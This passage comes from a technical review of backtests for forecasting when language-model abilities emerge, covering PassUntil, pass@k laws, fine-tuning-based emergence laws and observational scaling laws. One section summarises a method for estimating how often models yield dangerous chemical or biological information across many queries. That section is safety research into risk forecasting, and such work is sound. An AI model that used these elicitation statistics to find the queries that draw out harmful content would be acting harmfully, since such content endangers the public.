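| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's headline result is the first row, where the forecast from separate curves was off by 0.05% of the measured rate. This accuracy must be partly luck, because even 10,000 samples on each of the 164 problems would leave sampling noise of a few tenths of a percent. The same method was off by 2.9% on the other HumanEval test, 1.7% on Date Understanding, which asks for simple reasoning about dates, and 19% on Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a row of emojis. The single curve did better on Emoji Movie.

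These errors are small, but the forecast also covered only a small increase in scale. The largest model had 1.6 times the parameters and 1.6 times the training data of the next largest, so it used about 2.5 times the compute. The comparison also has no baseline forecast, such as predicting the same rate as the 1.5-billion-parameter model's.

On two of the tests, the held-out model still scored near zero. With one attempt at each of the 41 Emoji Movie questions, it would have had a 90% chance of getting none right. The experiment shows that many samples can reveal steady progress while scores are near zero, and that this progress continued through the held-out model. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted from near-zero scores when the score would become substantial.

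### Why guessing breaks the method

Hu and colleagues limit PassUntil to tasks on which a model that lacks the ability has a pass rate of zero, which rules out multiple-choice tests. More samples would not remove the effect of guessing. If a weak model tends to choose option B whatever the question is, it will have a high pass rate on every question whose answer is B, even over 100,000 samples. Only more questions would average the habit out. The law also doesn't fit multiple-choice tests, because exp(−cN⁻ᵃ) approaches zero for small models, while their pass rate would approach the guessing rate.

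Open-ended questions can have the same problem. Some films in the Emoji Movie task have common words as titles, and small models produced those titles about as often as large models did. The team removed these questions, but choosing which questions to exclude can itself bias a backtest.

### Tasks that improved faster than the law

Hu and colleagues also tested their models on eight tasks with deliberately odd patterns, such as rewriting dates in an invented format after seeing four examples. On five of them, the models improved faster and faster as they grew, so the points did not lie on a straight line after logarithms were taken twice. The other three tasks were harder to classify, mainly because the smallest models sometimes had no successes in 100,000 samples.

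A forecaster who drew a straight line through the smaller models' results would have predicted too low a pass rate for the larger ones, which is the dangerous kind of error in a safety forecast.

The team proved that if a task needs several steps to all succeed, and each step follows the law, progress on the whole task slows down because the hardest step increasingly limits it. This contradicts a popular explanation for sudden gains, which attributes them to tasks of this kind. The team suggests instead that a model may contain several mechanisms, or circuits, for the same task. One may work slightly in small models and improve slowly, while another starts out worse and improves faster. The pass rate follows the slow one until the fast one overtakes it, and the coming change may not be visible in scores from before that point.

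A curve based on two circuits fitted the results better than the original law. This is weak evidence because the two-circuit curve has twice as many adjustable constants and was fitted to at most seven models. The team call their check of the idea superficial, and they fitted the curves to all the models, holding none out to test predictions.

### Three laws for pass@k

The most thorough backtest of this type comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the Pythia models and tried to predict the largest, with 12 billion parameters. They sampled answers to 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a set of harder competition problems. Their measure was *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and s succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain a success:

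pass@k = 1 − (n − s choose k) / (n choose k)

If a model succeeds in 2 of 1,000 attempts at a task, its pass@1 is 0.2% and its pass@100 is 19%. A larger k therefore raises a near-zero score without changing the model.

They compared three laws for −log(pass@k), averaging the pass rate over problems before taking the logarithm. Averaging first keeps the value finite when a model fails some of the problems, unlike OpenAI's formula. The constants in each law depend on k.

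- **Compute:** E + A / Cᵃ, where C is training compute.
- **Parameters and data:** E + A / Nᵇ + B / Dᵍ, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- **Reference solutions:** E + A × (−log P)ʰ, where P is the average probability that the model gives to the benchmark's own written solutions.

E is the error that no amount of scale removes. The compute law provably follows from the law for parameters and data if developers always divide compute optimally between the two. The exponents are then related by a = bg / (b + g). If a developer divides compute badly, a model can do worse than its compute would suggest, which adds scatter to a forecast based on compute alone.

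As the team raised the compute limit on the fit set, the compute law's forecasts on GSM8K became reliable only once the strongest checkpoint in the set was within a factor of about 100 of the 12-billion-parameter model's compute, for 1 or 100 attempts. For 10,000 attempts, the checkpoint had to be within a factor of about 30. With only weaker checkpoints, the errors were larger and the fitted constants were unstable.

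At best, the relative error for 1 or 100 attempts was about 10%. This error is in the logarithm of the pass rate, so its effect on the forecast depends on the true rate. If the true rate is 2%, a 10% error gives a forecast of 1.4% or 3.0%. If it is 0.01%, the forecast is off by a factor of 2.5.

For 10,000 attempts, the relative error levelled off at a much higher value, somewhere below 100%. The forecasts may be better than this suggests, because with that many attempts the models solve nearly every GSM8K problem at least once. If the true rate is 99%, a forecast of 98% implies twice as many failures, which is already a relative error of 100%.

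| Law | GSM8K: compute range over which the fitted constants were stable | MATH: range over which the exponents were stable |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | factor of about 30 to 300 | factor of 1,000 |
| Parameters and data | factor of about 30 to 300 | 1,000 for parameters, 10 for data |
| Reference solutions | factor of about 100,000 | factor of 100 |

The reference-solution law stood out on GSM8K because checkpoints with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute were enough to give stable estimates of its constants. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this promising for long-range forecasts. Yet the law's predictions were no better overall than those of the other laws, slightly better for small k and slightly worse for large k. Even when the constants are stable, the held-out model can lie off the fitted curve, and this test had only one held-out model.

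The law also requires the probability that the held-out model assigns to the reference solutions, which nobody can measure before the model exists. A real forecaster would first have to predict that probability, and that prediction would have its own error. The law is more useful just after training, when measuring the probability takes far less compute than sampling thousands of answers.

On MATH, the reference-solution law lost its advantage in stability. Its exponent was stable over a factor of only 100, a smaller range than the compute law's. The authors don't know why the two benchmarks differ, so a forecaster can't assume that a range measured on one benchmark will hold for a new task.

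Guessing may affect these results too. GSM8K answers are often small whole numbers. If a random guess is right once in 1,000 attempts, a model that only guesses will almost certainly be right at least once in 10,000. Unless the checker also examines the reasoning, pass@10,000 partly measures how often a model produces plausible numbers. Lucky guesses are much less of a concern for tasks like writing a working program or breaking into a network.

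Evaluators need more than a million answers from each checkpoint to estimate pass@10,000 on 128 problems. The compute required for sampling is a larger obstacle for long agent tasks.

### A larger family, with the floor left out

Pythia is an old family, and its largest model is small by current standards. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They used a compute law like Schaeffer and colleagues' but without the irreducible error, so it predicts that a model with unlimited compute would get every question right. They fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the performance of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

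Across 12 benchmarks, the forecasts were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. The error was 1.7 points on HumanEval, 5.6 on GSM8K and 1.5 on LBPP, another coding test. The LBPP error was 13% of the actual score.

They also compared this direct approach with a common two-stage one, which predicts loss from compute and then the score from loss. The two-stage forecasts had about three times the error, which they attribute to first-stage errors growing in the second stage.

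These tests don't cover forecasts made from models that score near the level of guessing, because the team fitted the law only to models that scored at least five points above it. Lower scores varied too much and disturbed the fit. The team also found that extrapolation became reliable only above some amount of compute, which differed from task to task. A forecaster whose models all score near zero has no higher scores from which to find that threshold.

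The team extended the law to repeated attempts at HumanEval. They fitted it using models below the same compute limit and at most 32 attempts per task, then predicted results beyond those limits with an average error of 2.8 points. As in the Pythia experiments, pass rates rose faster with compute when models had more attempts. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that pass@1 grows as fast as pass@100.

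Training data can matter more than any of these refinements. When the team trained models on web text alone, the models' scores on code and maths stayed at the level of random guessing. A forecast from one series of models therefore holds only for later models trained on a similar mix of data. Developers may change that mix to improve on tasks that current models fail.

### How small errors grow with distance

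Even with the same data and design, a law fitted to small models can predict larger models poorly. *Small-Scale Experiments* examines this for pretraining loss, which is easier to predict than pass rates. It repeatedly fits the same type of law to independent samples of 128 training runs, with models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fitted curves nearly coincided around those sizes but diverged at larger ones, because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible loss, and small models' losses are too far above that limit to determine it.

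The researchers successfully extrapolated over about one order of magnitude, but only after trying many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training. With only 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could not reliably fit a law. With 64 they found one but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 their forecast was accurate.

Small models are also more sensitive to these choices. About 8% of random combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. If a developer does the same small amount of tuning at every size, the small models will tend to fall further short of their best possible results. Progress will then look faster than it is, and forecasts will overestimate the abilities of larger models.

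An error in loss can become a much larger error in pass rate, because under the law used by Hu and colleagues, the losses on all the tokens in an answer add up. If the forecast loss is wrong by 0.05 nats per token, the predicted pass rate for a 100-token answer is wrong by a factor of e⁵, or about 150, and the factor is larger for longer answers.

Pass-rate laws also estimate irreducible error poorly. For single attempts at GSM8K, Schaeffer and colleagues' compute law has an irreducible error of about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above 14%. Their law for parameters and data has an irreducible error of 3.87, which implies a ceiling of 2%. The two laws predicted the 12-billion-parameter model about equally well but would give very different forecasts for a much larger one. Later models from other developers have far exceeded both ceilings.

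### More queries of the same model

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to a larger number of queries while keeping the model the same. They ask how likely a model is to do something harmful at least once in many thousands of queries, given that it did nothing harmful in a test with a few hundred.

They measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour in one attempt. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it. In their formula, −log of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

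For example, suppose the top query in 100 has a probability of 0.01% and the top query in 1,000 has 0.1%. The values of −log p are 9.2 and 6.9, a ratio of 0.75. If −log p shrinks by the same ratio with each tenfold increase in queries, the probability is 0.6% for the top query in 10,000 and 2.1% for the top query in 100,000.

The team tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of 10 of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve for all the queries.

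The arithmetic resembles PassUntil's, where −log of the pass rate shrinks by a constant factor each time the model grows tenfold, but the justification is different. Jones and colleagues draw the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and extreme value theory describes how the largest of many such draws behaves. No comparable theory covers stronger models, because a new model is not another draw from the same source. The accuracy of their forecasts is therefore no evidence that a forecast for the next model will be right.

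*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also keeps the model fixed, and uses 10,000 samples in total to predict pass@k for values of k too large to measure directly. Methods like these can reduce the compute needed to estimate a current model's chance of success over many attempts. A forecast for the next model still requires a law for how that chance changes with scale.

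## Tests that fine-tune weak models to predict later success

Repeated sampling doesn't help on multiple-choice tests, where weak models can get answers right by guessing. A finer metric doesn't always help either. Snell and colleagues scored models on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, by the probability each model assigned to the correct answer. Scores still stayed flat across the weaker models before rising.

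Their own method instead fine-tunes each weak model on examples of the task until some of the models succeed, then uses the pattern of successes to estimate when stronger models will succeed without fine-tuning. Of the published backtests, theirs comes closest to the floor problem, because nearly every model in the fit set scored around chance before fine-tuning.

### How fine-tuning moves the emergence point

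The team used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They measured each checkpoint's *few-shot* score, with a handful of solved examples in the prompt, and its score after fine-tuning on the task. Both scores stayed flat and then rose as pretraining loss fell, but the fine-tuned score began to rise at a higher loss, and so in a weaker model. More fine-tuning data shifted this emergence point to still weaker models. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, fine-tuning on the full training set shifted it so far that even the weakest checkpoint was already past it.

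Shifting the emergence point seems to require changing the model's parameters. Putting five examples in the prompt instead of none did not meaningfully move it, and neither did prefix tuning, which trains a short artificial input but leaves the model's parameters unchanged. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model through small added matrices, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did, even at LoRA's smallest setting.

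Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or brings out an ability that is already there. Attention patterns control what earlier text a model draws on, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that copying learned patterns into an earlier checkpoint could make a missing ability appear. Some weak checkpoints may therefore lack only one component of an ability, though this doesn't show that fine-tuning supplies that component.

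### Extrapolating back to a handful of examples

The formula for the team's bent line, or hinge, is:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the floor score, A is the slope after emergence and E is the loss at which the task emerges. A higher E means that the task emerges in a weaker model. A second formula, the "emergence law", describes how E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

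E(D) = k × (log D)ᵃ + C

The team fit A, B, k, a and C together to the scores of all the fine-tuned models. They then set D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt to predict the emergence point without fine-tuning. An optional extra constant allows for a higher floor after fine-tuning, because a model can quickly learn which answer is most common.

Suppose the strongest model in the fit set has a loss of 1.9 nats, and the fitted constants are k = 0.005, a = 2 and C = 1.8. The emergence point is then 2.19 with 7,000 examples, 2.04 with 1,000 and 1.91 with 100. The analyst can observe all three because the fit set contains models on both sides of each point. With six examples, the law gives 1.82, which is lower than the loss of any model in the fit set.

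The last step is sensitive to the shape of the curve. We can draw curves with a = 1 and a = 3 through the same points at 100 and 7,000 examples. At 1,000 examples, the three curves differ by less than 0.05 nats. At six examples, they give emergence points of 1.72, 1.82 and 1.86, a range equivalent to roughly a fourfold difference in compute.

The smallest sets that still produce a visible rise, often a few hundred examples, are therefore the most informative, and the team gave them extra weight. The method also needs many fine-tuning runs. For GSM8K, the team fine-tuned eight checkpoints on the full training set and on two random samples at each of six smaller sizes, for 104 runs in total.

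### The backtest on four tasks

The fit set contained only checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model. The held-out models had 7 and 13 billion parameters and gained all four abilities by the end of training. All four predictions fell within the 0.1-nat error that Snell and colleagues allowed.

| Task | Predicted emergence point (nats) | Measured | Error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 0.041 | 1.825 to 1.869 |
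| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 0.022 | 1.813 to 2.003 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 0.003 | 1.781 to 1.843 |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 0.064 | 1.712 to 1.804 |

The uncertainty estimates did worse than the predictions. The measured point of emergence lies outside the 90% interval on MMLU and CoLA, and on GSM8K the method's own best estimate lies outside the interval. On CoLA, the ability emerged in a weaker model than the interval covered. If the ability were dangerous, an error in this direction would leave developers less time to prepare than they expected. The widths of the intervals also depend partly on a setting that the team adjusted to stabilize the calculation.

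A second check compared two versions of OpenLLaMA trained on different data. Their losses on their own data aren't comparable, so the team measured both on the same web text. The team correctly predicted that MMLU performance would emerge at a higher loss in the second version, and its predictions for both versions were within 0.03 nats. This suggests that the method can detect the effect of different pretraining data, provided the fit set includes models trained on those data.

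### How much compute a tenth of a nat represents

The LLaMA 2 models give a rough idea of how much compute the 0.1-nat tolerance represents. Meta trained them on the same 2 trillion tokens, so their training compute is roughly proportional to their size. Snell and colleagues report losses of 1.675 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.575 for the 34-billion-parameter one. A tenth of a nat therefore corresponds to about 2.6 times the compute, and a successful prediction could be too early or too late by about that factor.

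This tolerance is large compared with the forecast distances. To see how far ahead the method works, the team removed the latest checkpoints from the fit set and repeated the prediction. They measured distance as the ratio of the compute of the first model past the emergence point to that of the strongest remaining checkpoint. The longest successful prediction was 4.3 times on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 1.9 on CommonsenseQA and 2.3 on CoLA.

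At LLaMA 2's rate, increasing compute by a factor of 1.9 lowers loss by about 0.07 nats, and a factor of 2.3 lowers it by about 0.09. A forecaster who skipped the fine-tuning and guessed that CommonsenseQA and CoLA would emerge at the strongest checkpoint's loss might therefore also have passed. The same guess would be more likely to fail on GSM8K and MMLU, where the distances are about 0.14 and 0.15 nats. The paper compares the law with other versions of itself but not with a baseline forecast like this.

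### What happened at earlier cuts

The errors at each cut, in nats, show how quickly the method can break down.

| Latest checkpoints removed | MMLU | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.985 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 0.087 | 0.102 | 0.165 |
| 3 | 0.664 | 0.110 | 0.616 | 2.217 |
| 4 | 2.308 | 0.044 | 0.581 | 1.039 |

Only 6 of the 16 fits with checkpoints removed were within 0.1 nats. On CommonsenseQA, removing one checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to almost 1 nat. The largest MMLU error was greater than the loss at which MMLU emerged, which made that prediction useless.

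On GSM8K, the method failed with three checkpoints removed but succeeded with two and with four. The team used the earliest success for their reported distance of 3.9. They say the failure was probably noise, since the result only just missed the threshold and much of its uncertainty range lay within 0.1 nats.

This failure also weakens their claim that the method works without the three GSM8K checkpoints that were already past the emergence point. Loss falls as training continues, so those three are presumably the last three. The fit that missed is the one that excluded them. The tests using only GSM8K checkpoints at floor performance therefore produced one near miss and one success.

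The choice of fine-tuning examples mattered too. The team drew two random samples at each size and also fitted the law to each one separately. The predictions passed on all four tasks with the second sample, but only on GSM8K with the first, where the error on CommonsenseQA was 1.56 nats. A forecaster with only one sample would not have known whether it was one that gave accurate predictions.

MMLU has no formal training set, so the team fine-tuned on its test questions and measured performance on its separate validation questions. This avoids scoring models on questions they have seen, but it relies on thousands of examples in the same style as the scoring questions, which a forecaster may not have for a new and dangerous task. Because abilities were known to emerge on all four tasks, the backtest can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never emerges.

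### The forecast for APPS

For their APPS forecast, Snell and colleagues fine-tuned the LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on the programming problems, and the emergence point again moved to weaker models. The law predicted few-shot emergence at a loss of 1.36 nats. They converted this loss to a model size by fitting a curve to the losses of four LLaMA 2 models, read from a published graph. The result was about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of roughly 250 to 500 billion.

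This unchecked forecast is probably less reliable than the four-task results. Training a 325-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data as the 70-billion one takes about 4.6 times the compute, slightly more than the largest gap at which the backtest succeeded. The fit also used only three models, which the team describe as the minimum for a hinge. When they fitted three checkpoints at a time on the original four tasks, 8 of 12 fits were within 0.1 nats. Another method of estimating uncertainty widened the APPS interval to 225–830 billion parameters, and neither interval appears to include the error in converting loss to model size.

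LLaMA 2 may also be a poor guide to other models' coding ability, because Meta reportedly did not optimise its training data for code. A model trained on more code could succeed on APPS at a much smaller size without contradicting the forecast.

### Evidence from other models

There seems to be no independent replication of the four-task backtest, but other researchers have confirmed the effect behind it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) fine-tuned 56 base models from many developers, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For MMLU, they trained the models on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, on 600,000 maths examples. Many older models that had scored at chance then scored well above it. With more fine-tuning, the sudden jumps in scores gradually disappeared, and scores became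 predictable from much smaller models.

Their results also show how a few-shot forecast can go out of date. Before fine-tuning, models trained after November 2023 outscored older ones with the same compute by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The newer models probably scored higher at first because developers had begun to include material resembling the tests in pretraining, which acts like fine-tuning. If so, a forecast based on the older models would have put the emergence point too late.

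Loss may also be an insufficient measure of strength when models are pretrained differently. Within OpenLLaMA, checkpoints of different sizes but equal loss scored about the same after fine-tuning. But *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compares models of the same size that were pretrained differently, and finds that perplexity, which is calculated from loss, poorly predicts their performance after fine-tuning. On commonsense reasoning, predictions based on perplexity had an error rate of 69.4%, compared with 31.3% for the best single alternative.

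*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that the seed can also change when an ability emerges during training. All the OpenLLaMA checkpoints in the fit set came from one training run, so the intervals can't include this variation.

*Predicting Emergent Software Engineering Capabilities by Fine-tuning* extends the method to a task closer to current commercial use. It applies an emergence law to SWE-bench, in which models try to fix reported problems in real software projects. The researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 14 billion, raising success rates from 5% to as much as 44%. The fitted law explained 95% of the variation in the LLaMA results and 99% in the Qwen results, but these figures don't measure how accurately it predicts a larger model's performance. The 5% starting rate was also already above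 chance, because guessing gets almost nothing right on this task.

### Models trained with reinforcement learning

The emergence law predicts few-shot scores of base models, but developers now also train their models with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for correct answers it generates. RL can move the emergence point too. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied RL to early checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, and RL raised this to about 18%.

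That figure comes from successful runs. With some seeds, RL failed to improve some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens. The gains were also weaker on the harder MATH problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining substantially increased the gain from RL, while making the model four times as large did not. A forecaster who knows only the next model's size could therefore misjudge how much RL will improve it.

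RL can also enable models to solve tasks that their base models seemed unable to solve. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts such a task as gained if the model succeeds in at least 12.5% of 128 attempts after RL, and some tasks met this threshold. The proposed explanation is that a model must get many steps right in the same attempt to complete a long task. If a task has ten independent steps and a model gets each right half the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task in about 35% of attempts.

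*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) finds that RL extends a model's abilities only if pretraining has left room for improvement and the RL problems are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. A task on which the model scores near zero may be too hard to learn from directly, but a developer might still teach the model to do it by training on easier, related problems.

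A model's score after ordinary fine-tuning may not reliably predict its score after RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, fine-tuned models on worked solutions and then trained them with RL. In one set of experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the final scores. With a Qwen model, more fine-tuning raised the score before RL but lowered the score after RL.

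Pass@k with a large k and the loss on reasoning examples the model had not trained on were both better predictors. Bansal and colleagues likewise found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. Both studies predict how far RL will improve a model that already exists, which is easier than predicting the results of RL on a stronger model that nobody has trained.

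An RL version of the emergence law would vary the amount of RL given to weak models, then predict the results for stronger ones. No one seems to have published a backtest of such a law. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) tests a simpler kind of prediction, using a score measured on base models to predict how they will rank after further training. The paper reports results for three Qwen models trained with RL on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and their final ranking broadly matched the predicted one. With only three models, a random guess would get the exact order right one time in six.

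## Tests on public models from many developers

An analyst can also run a backtest without training any models, because developers and leaderboards have published benchmark scores for thousands of them. The analyst uses the scores of weaker or earlier models to predict those of stronger or later ones. Such a test can cover dozens of model families, far more than the experiments described so far. But the families differ in data, design and training methods, so compute alone predicts each model's capabilities poorly.

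### Measuring capability with other benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replace compute with measures calculated from a model's scores on standard benchmarks. They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar skills.

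A model that does well on one of these benchmarks usually does well on the others, so a few numbers can summarise all eight scores. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation between models. Each further component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first is roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

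The method has three equations:

S = γB

S = θ log C + ν

score = (1 − h) + h σ(β·S + α)

In the first equation, B is the list of a model's benchmark scores, γ holds the weights, and S holds the three resulting capability measures. The second relates these measures to training compute C. Its constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute. The third predicts the score on a new task. It multiplies each capability measure by a weight from β, adds the results, shifts the total by α and applies a sigmoid. The floor score is 1 − h, which the fit can set from 0 to 20%.

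Within one family, the second and third equations combine into a sigmoid in compute:

score = (1 − h) + h σ(w log C + b)

The slope w depends on both the task and the model family. Ruan and colleagues put models on a common scale by expressing each model's strength as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

### A cut at the compute of Llama 2 7B

For most tests, they set the cutoff at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, the training compute of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. This gave 47 models for fitting and 30 for scoring. They calculated the principal components from the 47 fitting models alone.

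The held-out model with the most compute, Llama 3 70B, used 75 times the compute cutoff. The gap in capability was smaller, because some models in the fit set were unusually good for their compute. Microsoft's phi-2, for example, solved 49% of the HumanEval programming problems, while the held-out Llama 2 70B solved 30% with 37 times phi-2's compute. BLOOM 176B, also held out, solved only 12%. Some of the test's predictions were therefore for models weaker than the best ones in the fit set.

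The four main tasks were unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. Earlier research had classified all four as emergent. The three capability measures predicted the held-out scores with much lower error than training compute did, and model size had the highest error.

The comparison favours the capability measures, however, because they come from the held-out model's own benchmark scores. Nobody can measure these before the model exists, whereas a developer can plan its compute in advance. The reference-solution law tested on the Pythia models has the same limitation. The backtest measures how well a model's scores on eight benchmarks predict its score on a new task. Such predictions can help a developer who has just trained a model and hasn't yet run an expensive test. To forecast the score of a model that hasn't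 been trained, the developer would also have to predict its capability measures.

### How near the floor the four tasks were

At the original cut, many models in the fit set already did arithmetic almost perfectly, which made the prediction trivial. The team therefore lowered the cut to a quarter of its original level for the two arithmetic tasks. They also removed GSM8K from the benchmarks used to measure capability, since a test of school maths may include the arithmetic being predicted.

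Ruan and colleagues write that they could often forecast the rise using only models that scored slightly above random guessing. Their published curves allow a rough check. For each curve, the table gives the score implied for a Llama 2 model with compute exactly at the cut, and the factor by which the odds of success multiply when compute increases tenfold.

| Task | Cut (FLOP) | Implied score at the cut | Factor for ten times the compute |
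|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 8.4 × 10²² | 9% | 7 |
| Persian questions | 8.4 × 10²² | 2% | 10 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 2.1 × 10²² | 16% | 245 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.1 × 10²² | 18% | 9 |

At the original cut, the implied arithmetic scores would have been 84% for subtraction and 46% for multiplication. Lowering the cut made the test much harder but didn't bring the scores down to the floor. If emergence means a score of 5%, three of the four tasks had already emerged below the cut.

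Only the Persian questions come close to a floor test. On the fitted curve, a Llama 2 model would reach 5% at about 2.8 times the compute at the cut, which is similar to the distances in the fine-tuning tests. The fit set also had very few scores above chance on this task, and the team note that the uncertainty range can widen in such cases.

The team later tested the method on three harder benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MATH, and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). Too few models in the fit set had informative scores on GPQA and MATH, so the team raised the cut to two and three times the level used for BIG-Bench Hard. They left out two other benchmarks because existing open models had not yet made meaningful progress on them.

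They needed higher scores because of the form of the third equation. If every model in the fit set scores zero, almost any weights β will fit, as long as α is low enough to keep the whole curve near zero, so the scores give no information about which capabilities the task requires or how steeply success will rise. A researcher working with old data can raise the cut until some scores are above zero, but a forecaster can't do this when the best existing model fails the task.

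A forecaster could instead borrow a slope from other tasks, but published slopes range from about 1.0 per tenfold increase in compute on two collections of agent tasks to 5.5 on subtraction. The two curves in the invented example near the start had slopes of 1 and 4, so this range would not have ruled out either.

### Which capabilities the weights pick out

Even when scores are above the floor, the weights may reflect coincidences in the fit set. XWinograd, a multilingual test of working out what a pronoun refers to, has the largest weight in the fitted formula for subtraction. One extra percentage point on XWinograd raises the predicted odds of a correct subtraction by 41%. Winogrande, a similar test in English, has a negative weight. There is no obvious reason for subtraction to depend on pronouns in this way, so the formula may not work for models trained differently.

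These odd weights come mostly from the third principal component, whose weight in the subtraction formula is more than six times that of the first. This makes the forecast harder to extend to future models, because the third component is less closely tied to scale. Ruan and colleagues found that the lower components generally rise with compute within a family, but less consistently than the first. In a larger set of models, Zhang and colleagues found that only the first of three components rose clearly with compute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for model size, using five components. It also reports that an alternative way of estimating capabilities had lower error than the principal-component method on 12 of 19 held-out subtasks, but that comparison did not hold out stronger models.

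The number of components needed also depends on the benchmarks. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) needed two components to explain 90% of the variation across the 57 subjects of MMLU, but eight for a set of 114 benchmarks pooled from nine leaderboards. Three components from eight benchmarks could therefore miss a skill that a new task requires. This may have happened when Ruan and colleagues tried to predict how well models convert text into phonetic symbols. Their forecast did not match the trend in stronger models, and they suggest their benchmarks may not cover the skill.

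The advantage over compute does not depend on one choice of cut. The team varied the cut to hold out between 5% and 60% of the models, and also tried splitting models by their accuracy on the task itself. In seven of eight comparisons, forecasts from three components had much lower total error than forecasts from compute or model size. Using many families also seems to help. When the team forecast from compute within a single family, Qwen1.5 and OPT each gave accurate predictions on one task but not on another.

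### Agent tasks and better prompting

Developers had not published training compute for the commercial models in the agent tests, so Ruan and colleagues instead held out the best-scoring 10% of models on each benchmark. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The forecasts were accurate, even though the held-out models scored more than 10 percentage points above the models used to fit the forecasts.

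These are only a few results, and GPT-4 accounts for much of the evidence on both benchmarks. When the team held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the forecasts were somewhat too low. Both benchmark scores are also averages over many tasks. An average can rise steadily while success on one task stays at zero, so an accurate forecast of the average does not show that the method can predict when a model will first succeed at a particular task.

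Compute alone also predicted the average score across BIG-Bench Hard tasks reasonably well, perhaps because averaging removes noise. Pimpale and colleagues describe similar findings by David Owen, who could predict overall BIG-Bench performance from compute but not performance on individual tasks.

Another set of forecasts shows how much elicitation can change the slope. On GSM8K, the team fitted one curve to answers given without written reasoning and another to answers given after step-by-step reasoning. At the cut, the curves imply that a Llama 2 model would score 6% without reasoning and 17% with it. At ten times the compute, the scores would rise to 17% and 61%. A forecaster who tested weak models without letting them reason would have underestimated both the current score and how fast it would rise.

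### Predicting from the release date

Pimpale and colleagues add the missing step of predicting a held-out model's general capability, then use that prediction to forecast its benchmark score. They test this on 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, splitting the models by release date.

They first tested how well each capability measure predicts benchmark scores when its value for the held-out model is known. The average error (RMSE) was 0.068 for the first principal component, 0.080 for Chatbot Arena ratings, 0.102 for training compute and 0.146 for release date.

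They then tested six complete methods for predicting benchmark scores from either compute or release date. Two predict the score directly with a sigmoid. The other four first predict a chat rating or the first principal component with a straight line, then convert it to a score with a sigmoid. The table gives the errors on frontier models.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
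|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
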